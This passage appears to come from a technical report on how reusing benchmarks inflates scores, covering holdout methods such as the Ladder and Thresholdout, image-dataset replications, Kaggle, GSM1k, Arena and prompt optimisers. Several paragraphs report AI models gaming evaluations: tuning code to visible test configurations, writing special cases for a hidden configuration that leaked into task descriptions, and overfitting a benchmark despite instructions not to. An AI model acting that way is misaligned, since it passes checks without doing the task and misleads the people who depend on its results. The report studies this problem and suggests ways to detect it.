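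This limits overfitting because a variant can only overfit to tasks that influenced its design. If a developer chooses a variant using only the output of a private algorithm, replacing one holdout task with a fresh one from the same population would barely change the probability of choosing any given variant. The chosen variant's chance of solving the original task is therefore at most e^ε times its chance of solving a fresh task. This holds for every task in the set, so the average holdout score is at most e^ε times the average population score. If ε is 0.05 and the chosen variants truly solve 50% of tasks on average, their holdout scores average at most 52.6%.

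The guarantee holds whatever the developer does with the output, because analyzing a private answer further cannot reveal more about the data. But privacy losses add up over successive answers. In the simplest accounting, ten answers with ε = 0.005 each lose as much privacy as one with ε = 0.05. This is why Thresholdout has a budget.

Small benchmarks need a lot of noise. On a benchmark of n tasks, one task can change the average score by 1/n, and the standard way to hide that change is to add noise with an average size of 1/(nε). For a single answer with ε = 0.05, the noise is about 0.2 percentage points on 10,000 tasks and 20 points on 100 tasks. A developer could not use the answer from the 100-task benchmark to tell which of two prompts is 5 points better.

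### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where entrants mostly care about the best score so far. The organiser chooses a step size. If a submission beats the leaderboard score by more than one step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise the leaderboard doesn't change, and the entrant learns only that the submission fell short.

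The table traces five submissions through a Ladder with a step of 5 points and 400 hidden tasks.

| Submission | Score on the hidden tasks | Score needed | Leaderboard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | any | 50% |
| 2 | 54.5% | above 55% | 50% |
| 3 | 58.25% | above 55% | 60% |
| 4 | 64% | above 65% | 60% |
| 5 | 66% | above 65% | 65% |

Submission 2 scores slightly higher than submission 1, but the difference could easily be luck, and the developer never sees it. Submission 3 passes the threshold, and its score is rounded up to 60%. This raises the threshold for submission 4, which falls short even though it solved 23 more tasks than submission 3.

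The Ladder needs relatively few tasks because its goal is easier than answering every query accurately. Blum and Hardt call this goal leaderboard accuracy, meaning that the published score must always be close to the true score of the best submission so far. In the example, the developer gets no estimate for submissions 2 and 4. The hardness results of Hardt, Steinke and Ullman apply to algorithms that must answer every query accurately, so they don't rule out the Ladder's guarantee.

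The proof counts what a developer could have seen. With a step of 5 points, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. A list of which submissions raised it, and to what value, therefore describes everything the developer has learned. Let η be the step size and t the number of submissions. There are at most (4t/η)^(1/η + 2) such lists, and Hoeffding's inequality can cover the variants that each of them might lead to. The chance that the published score is off by more than ε + η is then at most

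exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1).

With the best choice of step, the error after k submissions is of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Extra submissions barely increase it, but halving the error takes about eight times as many tasks. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can achieve an error of lower order than √((ln k)/n).

A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt give a second version that sets it from the data. It compares each submission with the current best task by task, and publishes the score if the lead exceeds one standard error of the difference. If two prompts give different results on 10 of 100 tasks, the standard error is about 3.2 points. The new prompt's score is then published if it gains seven tasks and loses three, but not if it gains six and loses four. A new prompt exactly as good as the current best would pass about 15% of the time, and they describe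 the method as a heuristic. It withstood the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, because random guesses rarely set new records and the attacker had few scores to combine. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

Entrants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own best score to beat. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tasks that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem arises when members of a team each have their own Ladder and share what they learn.

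### Answers that only say pass or fail

In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose revealing even less. The analyst studies one part of the data freely, then states a claim, such as "this variant solves more than half of all tasks", and a statistical test for it. The analyst learns only whether the claim passed on the holdout set. If each test would pass a false claim with probability at most p, and the analyst makes at most s tests and stops after k passes, the chance of accepting any false claim is at most s^k × p. The bound holds because the analyst's next claim can depend only on which earlier tests passed, so at most s^k different claims could arise.

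Suppose a developer plans up to 50 tests and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. If the developer stops once one claim passes, p has to be 0.001. A variant must then solve about 57% of 500 tasks, or 66% of 100, to support the claim that it solves more than half of all tasks. If the developer continues until three claims have passed, p has to be 0.0000004, and the variant must solve about 61% of 500 tasks, or 75% of 100.

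This is a small drawback for a developer who wants one variant that meets a fixed threshold. But the developer can't tell from a pass how capable the model is. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend keeping another holdout set to measure how strong the evidence is after a claim has passed.

### Benchmarks with many criteria

The Ladder reveals little because there is only one record to beat. Allouah and Duchi study benchmarks with several criteria, which users may weight as they like. For example, three variants might score 90%, 60% and 10% on coding and 10%, 60% and 90% on mathematics. Their averages are 50%, 60% and 50%, so a Ladder that tracks the average would publish nothing about the third. But for a user who cares only about mathematics, the third variant is the best by 30 points. A leaderboard that serves every user therefore has to reveal something about all three.

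Allouah and Duchi measure this with a quantity they call frontier capacity. It is the length of the longest possible sequence of submissions in which each beats all earlier ones by a set margin under some permitted weighting. With one criterion and a margin of 5 points, the sequence can have at most 21 submissions. With free weighting, the maximum length grows exponentially with the number of criteria, so on the order of ln k criteria are enough for each of k submissions to set a record.

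Once every submission can set a record, tracking the best score is as hard as answering arbitrary adaptive queries. The proof starts with k submissions, each a clear winner under its own weighting. It then shifts each submission's scores slightly, by an amount that depends on the answer to a statistical query. The margin keeps the submission in first place, so the leaderboard has to publish its score, which reveals the answer. A leaderboard that tracks all the best scores accurately could therefore answer k adaptive queries, which requires on the order of √k tasks. Publishing only the winner's name doesn't help, because an analyst can work out the score by comparing the submission with others whose scores are known. Restricting users to ranking submissions on one criterion at a time does help, because the √k requirement then appears only when the number of criteria is close to k.

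Allouah and Duchi found the same effect when they attacked four language-model benchmarks by combining random routers between two models. The table compares an attacker who sees a separate score for each criterion with one who sees only record-setting averages. The leaderboard gap is the largest difference during a run between the best published average and the best average on held-out questions. The figures are 90th percentiles over 250 trials. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

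| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Gap with separate scores | Gap with averages only | False winners with separate scores | False winners with averages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |

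The difference comes from how many routers the attacker learns about. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker learned the results of about 1,000 random routers per trial from the separate scores, but only about two from record averages. On HELM Lite, the attacker who saw only averages almost never learned about any router, which explains the 1%. LiveBench had only 204 reused questions, and there even record averages produced a false winner in three-quarters of trials.

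Their remedy is the Frontier Ladder, which keeps a list of score profiles, where a profile is one submission's scores on all the criteria.

1. For each new submission, find the weighting under which it would most improve on the profiles in the list.
2. Add noise to that improvement, and compare it with a threshold.
3. If it falls short, change nothing.
4. If it passes, add noise to the whole profile and put it in the list.
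5. Answer every request for a best score from the list alone.

The algorithm checks all permitted weightings, because a submission that looks useless to the current user may be the best for a later one. Frontier capacity limits how many profiles can enter the list, and the noise keeps each profile from revealing much about particular questions. The number of tasks needed grows roughly with the square root of that capacity, which nearly matches the lower bound that Allouah and Duchi prove. When the capacity is very large, they recommend a general method for adaptive queries, for which the number of tasks needed grows with √k, as usual.

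On the real benchmarks, they tested a simpler rule that adds no noise and publishes a profile only if it beats all earlier ones by a margin under some weighting. With a margin of half a point, the share of trials with false winners on HELM Capabilities fell from 93% to 67% with separate scores, and from 56% to 8% with averages. Wider margins reduced this share further but also kept real improvements from being published, which made the published scores less accurate.

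The attacks don't show how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Allouah and Duchi suggest that finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains hold up on fresh questions. The attacks do undermine Blum and Hardt's reassuring argument that researchers who respond only to clear new records are in effect running a Ladder on themselves. A developer who looks at ten sub-scores after every run has many more records to respond to.

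### What the guarantees are worth for 50 to 500 tasks

Many agent benchmarks have between 50 and 500 tasks, far fewer than the data sets in most of this theory. The tightest of the bounds for small benchmarks comes from *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). Its version of the Ladder returns a single bit for each submission, indicating whether the submission beat the best so far, and stops after a fixed number of improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so if there are seven improvements in 50 submissions, the other six can be arranged in about 14 million ways. The guarantee has to cover only those 14 million possible histories, rather than the 2^49 that unrestricted yes-or-no answers would allow.

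The table applies the formulas to 50 submissions at 95% confidence. Each entry is the guaranteed accuracy in percentage points, plus or minus.

| Method | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Hardt's Ladder, with the best step size | 91 | 71 | 40 | 18 |
| One-bit Ladder, at the seventh improvement | 47 | 33 | 15 | 5 |
| 50 variants fixed in advance, all scores shown | 28 | 19 | 9 | 3 |
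| Half the tasks held out, final variant scored once | 27 | 19 | 9 | 3 |

On 500 tasks, the original Ladder guarantees only that its published score is within 40 points of the true score, though the actual error would usually be much smaller. The one-bit version's guarantee is much stronger, but still weaker than the one from setting half the tasks aside. With that split, the developer can read every transcript in the remaining half and tune on it without limit. But the guarantee covers only one final variant, and it no longer holds if the developer uses the held-out half a second time.

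Thresholdout needs far more data. Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.4 million holdout items to answer 100 queries to within 10 points at 95% confidence with the smallest possible budget. The Frontier Ladder's theorem contains an unspecified constant of at least 1. Even with a constant of 1, it would require about 28,000 questions per criterion for 50 submissions on five criteria, at the same accuracy and confidence.

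Thresholdout does not work well on a small benchmark, even with the looser settings Dwork and colleagues used in their experiment. Suppose an evaluator splits 500 tasks into two sets of 250 and uses a threshold of 4 points. For a variant that solves half of all tasks and has not been overfitted to either set, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4.5 points. This difference would exceed the threshold by chance about 37% of the time, even without the added noise. If one set happened to be harder for every variant, most submissions could use up budget. With 10,000 items in each set, the standard error is 0.7 points and false alarms are very rare.

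Rogers, Srebro and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the noise-based methods in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2020). Even after they tightened the known bounds, the methods beat using fresh data for every query only when the data set and the number of queries were both large. They proposed Guess and Check, in which the analyst uses one part of the data to guess an answer and its margin of error, and an algorithm checks the guess against the rest. A correct guess reveals little about the data used for checking, so the guarantees stay tight for analysts who mostly don't overfit. In their experiments, Guess and Check beat the fresh-data approach from about 2,000 data points, four times the size of a 500-task benchmark.

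### Use with language models

As of December 2026, no operator of a language-model benchmark appears to have published results from running it under Thresholdout, the Ladder or the Generic Holdout. Allouah and Duchi used archived answers to simulate leaderboards that publish only record scores. The closest real use is by Bertran and colleagues, who applied their one-bit Ladder to AI agents that train other models.

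Their agents, built on Claude Opus, wrote and revised training code for eight data sets, including image classification and language modelling. Most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. Agents told only whether each new model had beaten the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw every score. With 5,000 examples and up to seven improvements in 50 submissions, the formula guarantees accuracies to within 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The agents' results suggest that a developer may lose little by hiding exact scores, but this has not been tested for prompts and scaffolds, where developers often learn more from reading failures than from the score.

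Bertran and colleagues also devised an overfitting test that needs no new data. One agent summarises its winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a fresh agent tries to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data. The fresh agents could mostly reproduce the results of ordinary strategies. The researchers then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, and these extra gains disappeared in the reproductions. The test detected all the overfitted checkpoints and correctly cleared 91% of the others. A scaffold with twenty lines of advice about particular tasks would probably fail a test like this, because the advice would not fit in the summary.

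Limiting feedback cannot make up for an unrepresentative set of tasks. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models speed up small programs for Apple's graphics chips. After each round, the model received its program's results on a few configurations, and the search kept the program if its overall score had improved. Gallego held out one more configuration until the end. Of 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on the visible configurations, 16 did not keep the gain on the hidden one. In nine of those 16, Gallego found that the model had tuned the code to the visible configurations. One program by Opus 4.7 ran eight times as fast as the original on the visible configurations and 10% slower on the hidden one. The guarantees in this section assume randomly sampled tasks, so they would not cover a handful of chosen configurations like these.

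Three of Gallego's task descriptions had also named the hidden configuration by mistake. Some models wrote special code for it, and their programs passed the final check. When Gallego removed the names and reran the search, all four special cases the leak had prompted disappeared.

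## Observation: test sets and leaderboards used for years

Machine learning researchers were reusing test sets long before anyone tuned prompts. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), gives the usual rule that the test set should stay locked in a "vault" until the analysis is finished. In practice, researchers posted their test sets online, and thousands of papers reported scores on the same few. The worst-case theory allows for very large errors after so much reuse, but two overlapping groups of researchers looked for those errors in 2019 and found little sign of them.

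### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs. A program has to name the object in each one, choosing from ten categories in CIFAR-10 and a thousand in ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took new CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and new ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals. Crowd workers then picked out the ImageNet images that showed each object, following much the same instructions as before. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images and the new ImageNet set had 10,000.

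They then tested models from about a decade of research. Every model scored lower on the new images.

| Test set | Model | Original score | New score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
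| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The rankings hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell to third place and the fourth-best rose to first, but their scores were nearly equal on each set. AlexNet ranked 64th on both sets.

A drop like this could mean that the new images are an unlucky sample, that they are harder, or that the models overfitted to the old test set. An unlucky sample can't explain it, because 10,000 images give a margin of error of at most 1 point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If years of tuning had overfitted the newer models, their gains should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the original test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

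These slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that scores 98% makes few mistakes on either set and has less room to fall. Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model that allows for this. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

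Φ⁻¹(score) = (skill − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

If all the images become harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(score) falls by the same amount for every classifier. For the three CIFAR-10 classifiers in the table, it falls by 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45, so the better classifiers show no sign of having overfitted more. For the three ImageNet classifiers, it falls by 0.36, 0.34 and 0.31. The difference between the falls for the best classifier and AlexNet is equivalent to about 1.5 points of accuracy, which could be mild overfitting, sampling error or a flaw in this model of difficulty.

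Small changes in how images are chosen can make a test set much harder. Recht and colleagues had at least ten crowd workers judge each ImageNet candidate and recorded the share who picked it. For the version in the table, they chose images so that these shares matched those for the original images. When they instead chose the ten images picked most often in each category, the average score was 2 points higher than on the original set. Average scores on the two versions differ by 14 points, even though both contain correctly labelled photographs from the same pool.

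The matched version should have been about as hard as the original, so its 12-point drop still needed explaining. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to selection bias in the new test set. With so few votes per image, some candidates got a high share by luck, so the selected images were less recognisable than their shares suggested. Correcting for this left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

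Recht and colleagues caution that reuse might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, without changing the rankings or the slopes. A researcher could detect this only with a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

In Kaggle competitions, the organisers split the test data at random into a public part, which determines the scores that entrants see during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final result. Entrants can tune to the public part for months but get no feedback from the private part. The public score minus the private score therefore directly estimates how much tuning has inflated the public score.

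Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In all but one of these, the two scores rose together and were nearly equal. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, some competitions showed a gap, usually of less than 1 point.

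Some of these results would be expected even without any special resistance to overfitting. The largest competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples, so the standard error was at most 0.1 points. By the formula σ√(2 ln k), picking the best of that many submissions would inflate the score by less than half a point. A speech recognition competition is a better test because it had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples. The formula gives a possible inflation of about 4 points, and deliberate attacks could inflate the score far more. Yet the top submissions scored about 1 point higher on the private data than on the public data.

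Roelofs and colleagues found traces of overfitting. They calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts, and most common among the top submissions. Each team's first submission, which had the least opportunity to overfit, came closest to the pattern expected from chance. With so many test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable, so the overfitting may be too small to matter.

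Five competitions had much larger gaps. In one, the split wasn't random. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from the brain recordings of only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had only 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers, partly because the gap narrowed among the very best submissions, whereas overfitting would widen it. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. This matters for scaffold tuning because the competitions they set aside are the closest in size to an agent benchmark.

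Later papers sometimes cite this work as evidence about rankings. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), for example, describes public Kaggle scores as a remarkably good guide to the private ranking. But Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because chance alone can reorder teams when many have nearly equal scores.

Automated tuning also does limited harm in many cases. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed searches over the settings of learning algorithms, from studies that reported both validation and test scores. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, meaning that the final settings did no worse on new data than any the search had found earlier. In the other 40%, the final settings did at least slightly worse.

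### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers mostly respond to clear new records. The evidence for this is only indirect, and the explanation applies less well to benchmarks with many sub-scores. Kaggle showed entrants the score of every submission, so any protection against overfitting came from the entrants' habits, not from the scoring system.

Another explanation is that the models made similar predictions. If two models each classify 75% of images correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of images. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that ImageNet models agreed far more often than their accuracies alone would imply, as did models from large automated searches. They proved that similarity reduces overfitting, because choosing among a thousand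 near-copies is little different from choosing among a few distinct models. This explanation has the most direct support, since the researchers measured the similarity on ImageNet itself. Recht and colleagues also noticed many shared errors on CIFAR-10.

The number of possible answers also affects how much reusing a test set can bias scores. An attacker can turn a bad list of yes-or-no guesses into a good one by reversing it, but with a thousand categories, learning that a guess is wrong leaves 999 others. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The Advantages of Multiple Classes for Reducing Overfitting from Test Set Reuse*, proved that with m classes, n test examples and k submissions, the worst-case bias is at most about the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is roughly 2 points for 1,000 submissions on ImageNet's 50,000 images, compared with 10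 for a two-class problem of the same size. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because Roelofs and colleagues found similar results in 40 competitions scored with a measure normally used for yes-or-no predictions.

Most agent tasks have a practically unlimited number of possible answers, so an attacker would learn nothing from random guessing. The router attack by Allouah and Duchi avoids this problem by reducing every question to a choice between two existing models.

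Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, questioned the assumption that analysts make the best possible use of everything they have learned. They modeled analysts who either gradually forget old results or stay anchored to early ones. The less an analyst carries forward, the closer the error bounds come to those for queries fixed in advance. These models are plausible for people, but the argument is mathematical, and nobody measured how much real researchers remember. The models apply less well to an automated search that logs every run and rereads the log before each edit.

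Finally, image researchers were limited to networks trained with standard methods on a fixed training set, and their design choices could encode little about particular test images. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) uses this idea to estimate overfitting from the number of bits needed to describe a model to an expert who knows everything published before the test set was created and has been asleep since. If the description takes 500 bits, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between measured and true accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 images to about 6 points with 95% confidence. For a benchmark of 100 tasks, the same calculation gives a limit of more than 100 points, so it provides no guarantee.

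These explanations are compatible, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed. Recht and colleagues said their own results gave little reason to prefer one over another.

### Fresh questions for language models

For language models, the nearest equivalent of the ImageNet study concerns GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Its 1,319 test questions are public, so they may be in the training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, which people wrote without help from language models. The researchers matched these to the originals on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved them.

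Some families of models scored consistently lower on the new problems, by up to 8 points in the final version of the paper and up to 13 in the first. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. For a model that solves 80% of each set, the difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce a 2-point drop but is unlikely to produce an 8-point one.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops in score, which is consistent with their having memorised some of the questions. But the relationship was only moderate, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on very similar problems or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Only choosing between versions this way is tuning in this report's sense.

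In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) got fresh questions more easily by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Every model they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. This result is harder to interpret than GSM1k's, because larger numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so even a model that had never seen GSM8K might do worse.

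### Many private variants, one published score

Language model developers also compete on leaderboards based on votes. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Since users keep asking new questions, nobody can memorise the test, but a developer can still submit many variants and publish only the best.

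In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. They also submitted two identical copies of a model and got two different ratings, which shows that a developer can gain from luck alone. If 27 variants are equally good and their ratings have independent errors, the highest rating will be about two standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 10 rating points, that is 20 points, which would raise the model's predicted win rate against an equally good model from 50% to 53%.

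The organisation behind the leaderboard objected that the paper's simulation treated the variants as equally good, when in fact they differ and the winner may be the one people prefer. It also said that a company that chooses to test more variants is not treating others unfairly. The first objection is correct, since part of a winner's lead is real whenever variants differ in quality. But some of the lead is still luck, and readers can't tell how much without knowing how many variants the company tried and how much their ratings varied. Votes cast after the company chooses a variant are free of this bias, so a rating based only on those votes would show how much of the lead is real.

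Private testing can also shape a model to the voters' tastes. Meta advertised Llama 4 with the Arena rating of an experimental version optimised for conversation, which was not the model the public could download. New votes would not correct for this tuning, because the experimental version may really have been better at winning votes.

### Keeping the test private

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks taken from developers' technical reports and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning they could no longer separate the best models. Benchmarks with private test data saturated as fast as public ones. If overfitting to public questions were the main reason scores rise, the private benchmarks should have lasted longer. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than those written by crowd workers.

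The facts fit the obvious explanation that models got better and harder questions took longer to solve, but the comparison can't rule out overfitting. Even when the questions are private, developers may still see the scores and tune to them. Benchmark makers may also be more likely to hide questions when they expect heavy competition, which would make private benchmarks look worse than they are.

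A simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) illustrates another limit of keeping benchmarks private. In the simulated market, companies invest in whatever raises benchmark scores, and customers are satisfied only if a model has the abilities they need. Making benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private questions rewarded. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence about real companies.

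### Contamination, changing tasks and tuning

Suppose a language model with a particular scaffold scores 90% on an old benchmark and 82% on a new version. The model may have memorised old questions, the new questions may be harder, or the developer may have tuned the scaffold to the old questions. Any mixture of the three could produce the same 8-point drop. If the new questions were easier instead, they could hide overfitting by raising the new score.

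Better comparisons can separate some of these causes. A model whose training ended before the old benchmark appeared can't have memorised its questions. If nobody tuned the model's scaffold on either version, its drop in score measures the change in difficulty. A random split, as on Kaggle, removes the change in difficulty. To isolate tuning, an evaluator has to hold the model fixed and compare the scaffold before and after tuning on both sets of tasks. Neither ImageNet nor GSM1k offers that comparison.

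The historical record is also selective. Researchers studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because both had stayed popular for almost a decade. People might have abandoned a benchmark they overfitted quickly before anyone thought to rebuild its test set.

### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

Hardt, who worked on several of these studies, has since written a book about benchmarks. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in an interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that their main scientific product is rankings, because accuracies rarely carry over from one data set to another but the order of models often does. His example is ImageNot, a data set that researchers designed to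 differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The difficulty model above shows how this can happen. Harder images lower every score, but a more skilled classifier still beats a less skilled one. Luck that all the models share doesn't change their order either, and similar models share a lot of it. Overfitting changes the order of two models only if the weaker one has overfitted more, by a margin larger than the true difference between them.

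Hardt thinks that language models have weakened this protection in two ways. First, ImageNet models all learned from the same training images, but each language model has its own training data, and some have trained more on the kind of task being tested. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same extra training on that kind of task before testing, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. Second, language-model benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking, and with some ways of combining them, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

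If a developer spends weeks tuning the scaffold for one model and runs competing models with default settings, the ranking partly measures the developer's effort, as it does when practice is unequal. Rankings are also little help to a safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model can complete a dangerous task. The evaluator needs the absolute score, which replicates badly.

### How scaffold tuning differs

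The reassuring results come from large test sets. A score of 50% has a standard error of 0.2 points on ImageNet's 50,000 images and 5 points on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Someone tuning a scaffold by hand tries far fewer variants than Kaggle competitors do together, but this only slightly offsets the larger standard error. By the selection formula, picking the best result could inflate the score by less than half a point across the 35,247 submissions in the largest Kaggle competition, and by up to 14 points across 50 variants on 100 tasks.

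Feedback also differs. Kaggle entrants saw a single number for each submission, while a scaffold developer can read every step of every failed attempt. Image researchers were in between, since they had the test images and labels and could have studied each mistake. But they had few ways to use what they found, because changing a network's design does not readily fix its answer for a particular photograph.

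A scaffold developer can do that with a single line of text or code. The resulting scaffold may contain special rules for individual tasks, which would make it very different from the similar, conventionally trained models that Mania and colleagues studied. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, software engineer Dan Luu describes an extreme example of overfitting in ordinary programming. Luu had an AI agent spend a month writing a program that searches text for patterns, with instructions not to overfit to the benchmark that measured its speed. The program was 1.4 times as fast as a leading alternative on that benchmark but 10 times slower on a different set of searches, some of which took so long that Luu gave up waiting.

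Luu's agent was writing a program rather than a scaffold, and one uncontrolled trial doesn't show how common such failures are. But the benchmark was fairly comprehensive, and the agent had no access to hidden answers and wasn't told to cheat. Like the people and software that tune scaffolds, it had a fixed set of tests, repeated feedback and the freedom to write any code that raised the score.

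## Experiments: choosing prompts on a small set of tasks

Unlike the ImageNet and GSM1k studies, experiments on prompts can isolate the effect of tuning. They are also easy to run, because a program can write and score hundreds of prompts in a day.

### Few-shot learning with a hidden validation set

Around 2020, researchers reported that language models could learn a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which they called few-shot learning. But many of them had used far more examples than that to choose the prompt's wording. The paper introducing CLIP, an image classifier, reported how well it did on ImageNet with no training examples, even though its prompts and category names had been tuned on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

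In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how well prompts perform when they are chosen using only a few examples. They tested nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they had five examples and about twelve candidate prompts. One way they chose prompts was cross-validation, with four examples in the prompt and the fifth as the test.

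On average, the prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and using 40 examples instead of five did not clearly help.

The 5 to 7 points are probably a slight overestimate. Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its accuracy on about 120 test questions, so selection bias inflates that prompt's score. The comparison with the average prompt doesn't have this problem, and it shows that five examples are hardly enough to choose a prompt.

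### How prompt optimisers work

Programs called prompt optimisers now do much of this tuning. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called OPRO. At each step, OPRO gives a language model the 20 best instructions so far, their scores and three example tasks, and the model writes eight new instructions. The default 200 steps produce up to 1,600 candidates. OPRO scored them on about 260 training problems for GSM8K and on at most 50 for each task in a collection of harder reasoning problems. Its best-known instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2% on the GSM8K test questions, compared with 71.8% for the standard "Let's think step by step".

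By default, OPRO has no validation set, so it uses the same problems to guide the search and to choose the final instruction. When Yang and colleagues set one aside to check for overfitting, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. This suggests the search was finding better instructions, but it doesn't rule out inflated training scores, since the curves would also move together if every training score were 10 points too high. On GSM8K, they listed the instructions with the highest test accuracy, which is selection on the test set. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so this selection can't explain most of the 8-point gain.

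*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) introduced MIPRO, which prepares all its candidate instructions and examples before it starts searching for the best combination. It runs the program on training tasks and keeps the successful attempts as worked examples. A language model then writes a set of instructions. Finally, a statistical model predicts which combinations will score well and updates its predictions after each trial. MIPROv2 is a later version.

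Their results also show why a held-out score should be compared with a baseline. On a set of logic puzzles, MIPRO's prompts raised the original program's score from 57.0% to 74.6% on the training tasks, a gain of 17.6 points, and from 69.1% to 79.4% on the test tasks, a gain of 10.3 points. Because the test tasks were easier to begin with, the final scores alone would hide the larger gain in training. Over all seven of their benchmarks, with up to 500 training tasks each, the training gain exceeded the test gain by about 2 points on average.

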